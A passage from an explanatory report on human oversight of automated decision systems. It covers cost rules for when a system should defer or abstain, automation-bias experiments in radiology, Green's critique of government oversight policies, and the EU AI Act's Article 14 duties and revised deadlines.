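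*Transparent systems, opaque results* also reports, from research on diagnostic automation, that people rely more on a system as it becomes more reliable, but less than its reliability would justify. This complicates the idea of complacency, because a reviewer can trust a good system too little on average and still miss most of its rare errors.

### How a system can abstain or defer

A fixed domain treats every case in a category the same way, but a system can also decide case by case whether to answer. It can abstain, giving no answer, as METEO did when a parse failed, or it can defer, passing the case to a person. The decision to defer should depend on both how uncertain the system is and how well that person would do.

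Suppose the system's answer to a particular case is wrong with probability *p*, and an error costs *L* minutes. A person who handles the case from the start takes *k* minutes and is wrong with probability *h*. A reviewer takes *r* minutes and catches a share *c* of errors. The expected costs are:

- **Use the answer:** *pL*
- **Review it:** *r* + (1 − *c*)*pL*
- **Hand the case over:** *k* + *hL*

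Without a reviewer, the system should defer whenever *p* is greater than *h* + *k*/*L*. If abstaining has a fixed penalty *a*, because the case goes unanswered, the system should abstain when *p* is greater than *a*/*L*.

With the error rates from the worked example, two minutes for review and ten for handling a case, the expected costs in minutes are:

| | Inside the domain (30% catch rate) | Outside the domain (70% catch rate) |
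|---|---|---|
| *An error costs 600 minutes* | | |
| Use the answer | 0.6 | 30 |
| Review it | 2.4 | 11 |
| Hand it over | 16 | 16 |
| *An error costs 6,000 minutes* | | |
| Use the answer | 6 | 300 |
| Review it | 6.2 | 92 |
| Hand it over | 70 | 70 |

When errors do fairly little harm, it's best to use the system's answers inside the domain without review and to review those outside it. When errors do ten times as much harm, people should handle the cases outside the domain themselves. Review inside the domain is then almost worth the effort, and would be if reviewers caught slightly more errors.

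These rules need the true value of *p*, but the system has only an estimate. Its estimates are calibrated if, for example, about 2 percent of the answers to which it gives a 2 percent chance of error are wrong. Estimates that are calibrated on familiar cases can be badly calibrated on unfamiliar ones. When the system is confident in a wrong answer, its estimate is low but the true risk is high, so a system following the rule will use the answer.

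In the worked example, the 1,000 cases that leak past the boundary are as error-prone as other outside cases, so they contain 50 errors. But the system may fail to recognise a case as unfamiliar because it has misread the case, and then it will probably answer wrongly too. If the leak rate stays at 5 percent but 30 percent of the leaked cases go wrong, they contain 300 errors. Narrowing then leaves 570 errors in total, far more than the 324 that review leaves.

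A stricter threshold won't help if the system's error estimates for the leaked cases are as low as those for ordinary cases. If it estimates a 0.1 percent chance of error for each case of either kind, any threshold strict enough to send the 1,000 leaked cases to a person would also send the 80,000 ordinary ones.

A confident answer can also mislead the person who is supposed to correct it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced ones.

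Other tests have found much smaller effects. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching*, wrong AI feedback reduced accuracy by 9.6 percent among radiography students and 4.3 percent among qualified radiographers, though the feedback helped overall. Both results are still reasons to hand a doubtful case to a reviewer without the system's answer. Asking for an independent judgement first may not be enough. Half of the participants in the heart-sound experiment classified each recording before seeing the AI's answer, but their final accuracy was no better overall than the other half's. As the AI got worse, its answers lowered their final accuracy below their unaided accuracy.

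A safer design also uses signals other than the system's confidence, such as a list of permitted medicines. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes a sequence for software agents in which fixed rules block dangerous actions, other rules allow low-risk ones, and a person decides the rest. The rules depend on how much damage an action could do and whether anyone could undo it, which is *L* in the notation above. An engineer can often estimate *L* in advance, even when the system's estimate of *p* is worthless. These rules wouldn't have singled out the Hurricane Lee mistranslation, because every weather alert has a high *L*, so the weather service would still have had to review them all, as it did.

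### Who is responsible for the remaining errors

The developer largely determines the system's error rates and how well software enforces the domain. The organisation using the system decides how many cases each reviewer gets and who handles the cases outside that domain. The reviewer controls only how carefully to look in the time allowed, yet is often the easiest person to blame because their name or signature is attached to the decision. In the later stages of Utah's pilots, for example, a prescription will carry the name of a physician who may never have read it.

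Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that governments have made this problem worse. Green surveyed 41 policies and found that some restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, some let officials override the machine, and some require "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that an official who approves everything can satisfy the first kind of policy, that people given discretion tend to override algorithms in the wrong cases, and that explanations meant to make oversight meaningful can increase trust in wrong answers.

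London police judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. In several parts of the United States, judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, and some were harsher towards Black defendants than towards white defendants with the same risk score.

Green's second objection is that these ineffective oversight rules also do harm. They give officials a "false sense of security" about a flawed system, and they shift accountability from the leaders who chose it to frontline staff with little power over it. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a commercial risk score in sentencing, provided they kept their discretion and received a warning about the score's weaknesses. Green objects that this left judges to correct errors they had no reliable way of recognising.

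Green would require an agency to explain in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, and to give evidence that any planned human oversight works. The public would have to review and approve this justification before the agency could use the system. If officials wouldn't trust an algorithm without frequent overrides, Green thinks they should improve it or stop using it. In this report's terms, Green would narrow the domain, possibly to nothing, before relying on human review.

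One reply is that much of Green's evidence concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. A reviewer can't check these against a right answer the way a translator can check a draft against the original. Even so, reviewers sometimes catch wrong predictions. Green cites an evaluation of a child-welfare tool in Pennsylvania in which staff overrode many of the tool's errors.

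Others accept that oversight often fails and try to work out what would make it effective. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) considers the overseers and the circumstances in which they work, then compares its conclusions with the EU's proposed rules. The experiments give this approach some support, since people monitored well when they had no other task. But the approach puts the burden of proof on the organisation that claims its reviewers are effective, as Green wants.

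A third reply is that imperfect review still prevents harm. In the worked example, a catch rate of only 30 percent would cut errors from 1,080 to 756. Green would answer that this comparison assumes the organisation would use the system anyway. If the promise of review persuades it to use the system on the outside cases, where people make 200 errors, then review has helped cause most of the 756. The comparison should therefore be with the number of errors that would have occurred without the promise, which differs between organisations.

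More of the responsibility can also go to those who control the system, as with IDx-DR, whose maker accepts liability for the results. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that physicians share accountability with hospitals and developers, who can look for patterns across thousands of patients. A physician who sees one wrong answer can't tell whether it's an isolated mistake or the start of a malfunction.

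### Intended purpose and human oversight in EU law

According to Verfassungsblog (2025), how much automation the law accepts always depends on how far people are involved. The European Union's AI Act makes this connection explicit for high-risk systems, such as those used in employment, education and border control. The provider, usually the developer, must state the system's intended purpose, including the context and conditions of use. This is a legal version of an operating domain. Article 14 then requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively, both in its intended use and under reasonably foreseeable misuse.

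Article 14 lists five things the overseer must be able to do:

1. understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for malfunctions;
2. remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much;
3. interpret its output correctly;
4. decide not to use it, or override its output;
5. intervene or stop it safely.

The Act also requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to follow the instructions for use and assign overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This addresses some of Green's concerns about responsibility, because neither the provider nor the deployer can meet its duties just by naming a reviewer. The Act's reference to foreseeable misuse also makes it harder for a provider to rely on a warning that it knows people will ignore.

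Article 14 requires that overseers be able to remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on a system, but it doesn't set a minimum share of errors they must catch. Even professionals followed wrong advice in several of these experiments. A provider could describe this tendency in a training manual without learning how many errors its customers' staff catch. Stating a system's purpose also doesn't confine it to that purpose unless software or the deployer enforces the limit.

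These duties don't yet apply. The EU postponed them in the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III. The original date was 2 August 2026, according to another law firm, Reed Smith. For AI built into products covered by Annex I, including medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. A company selling an AI diagnostic device in Europe has until then to meet the Act's human oversight requirements, although existing medical device law already applies.
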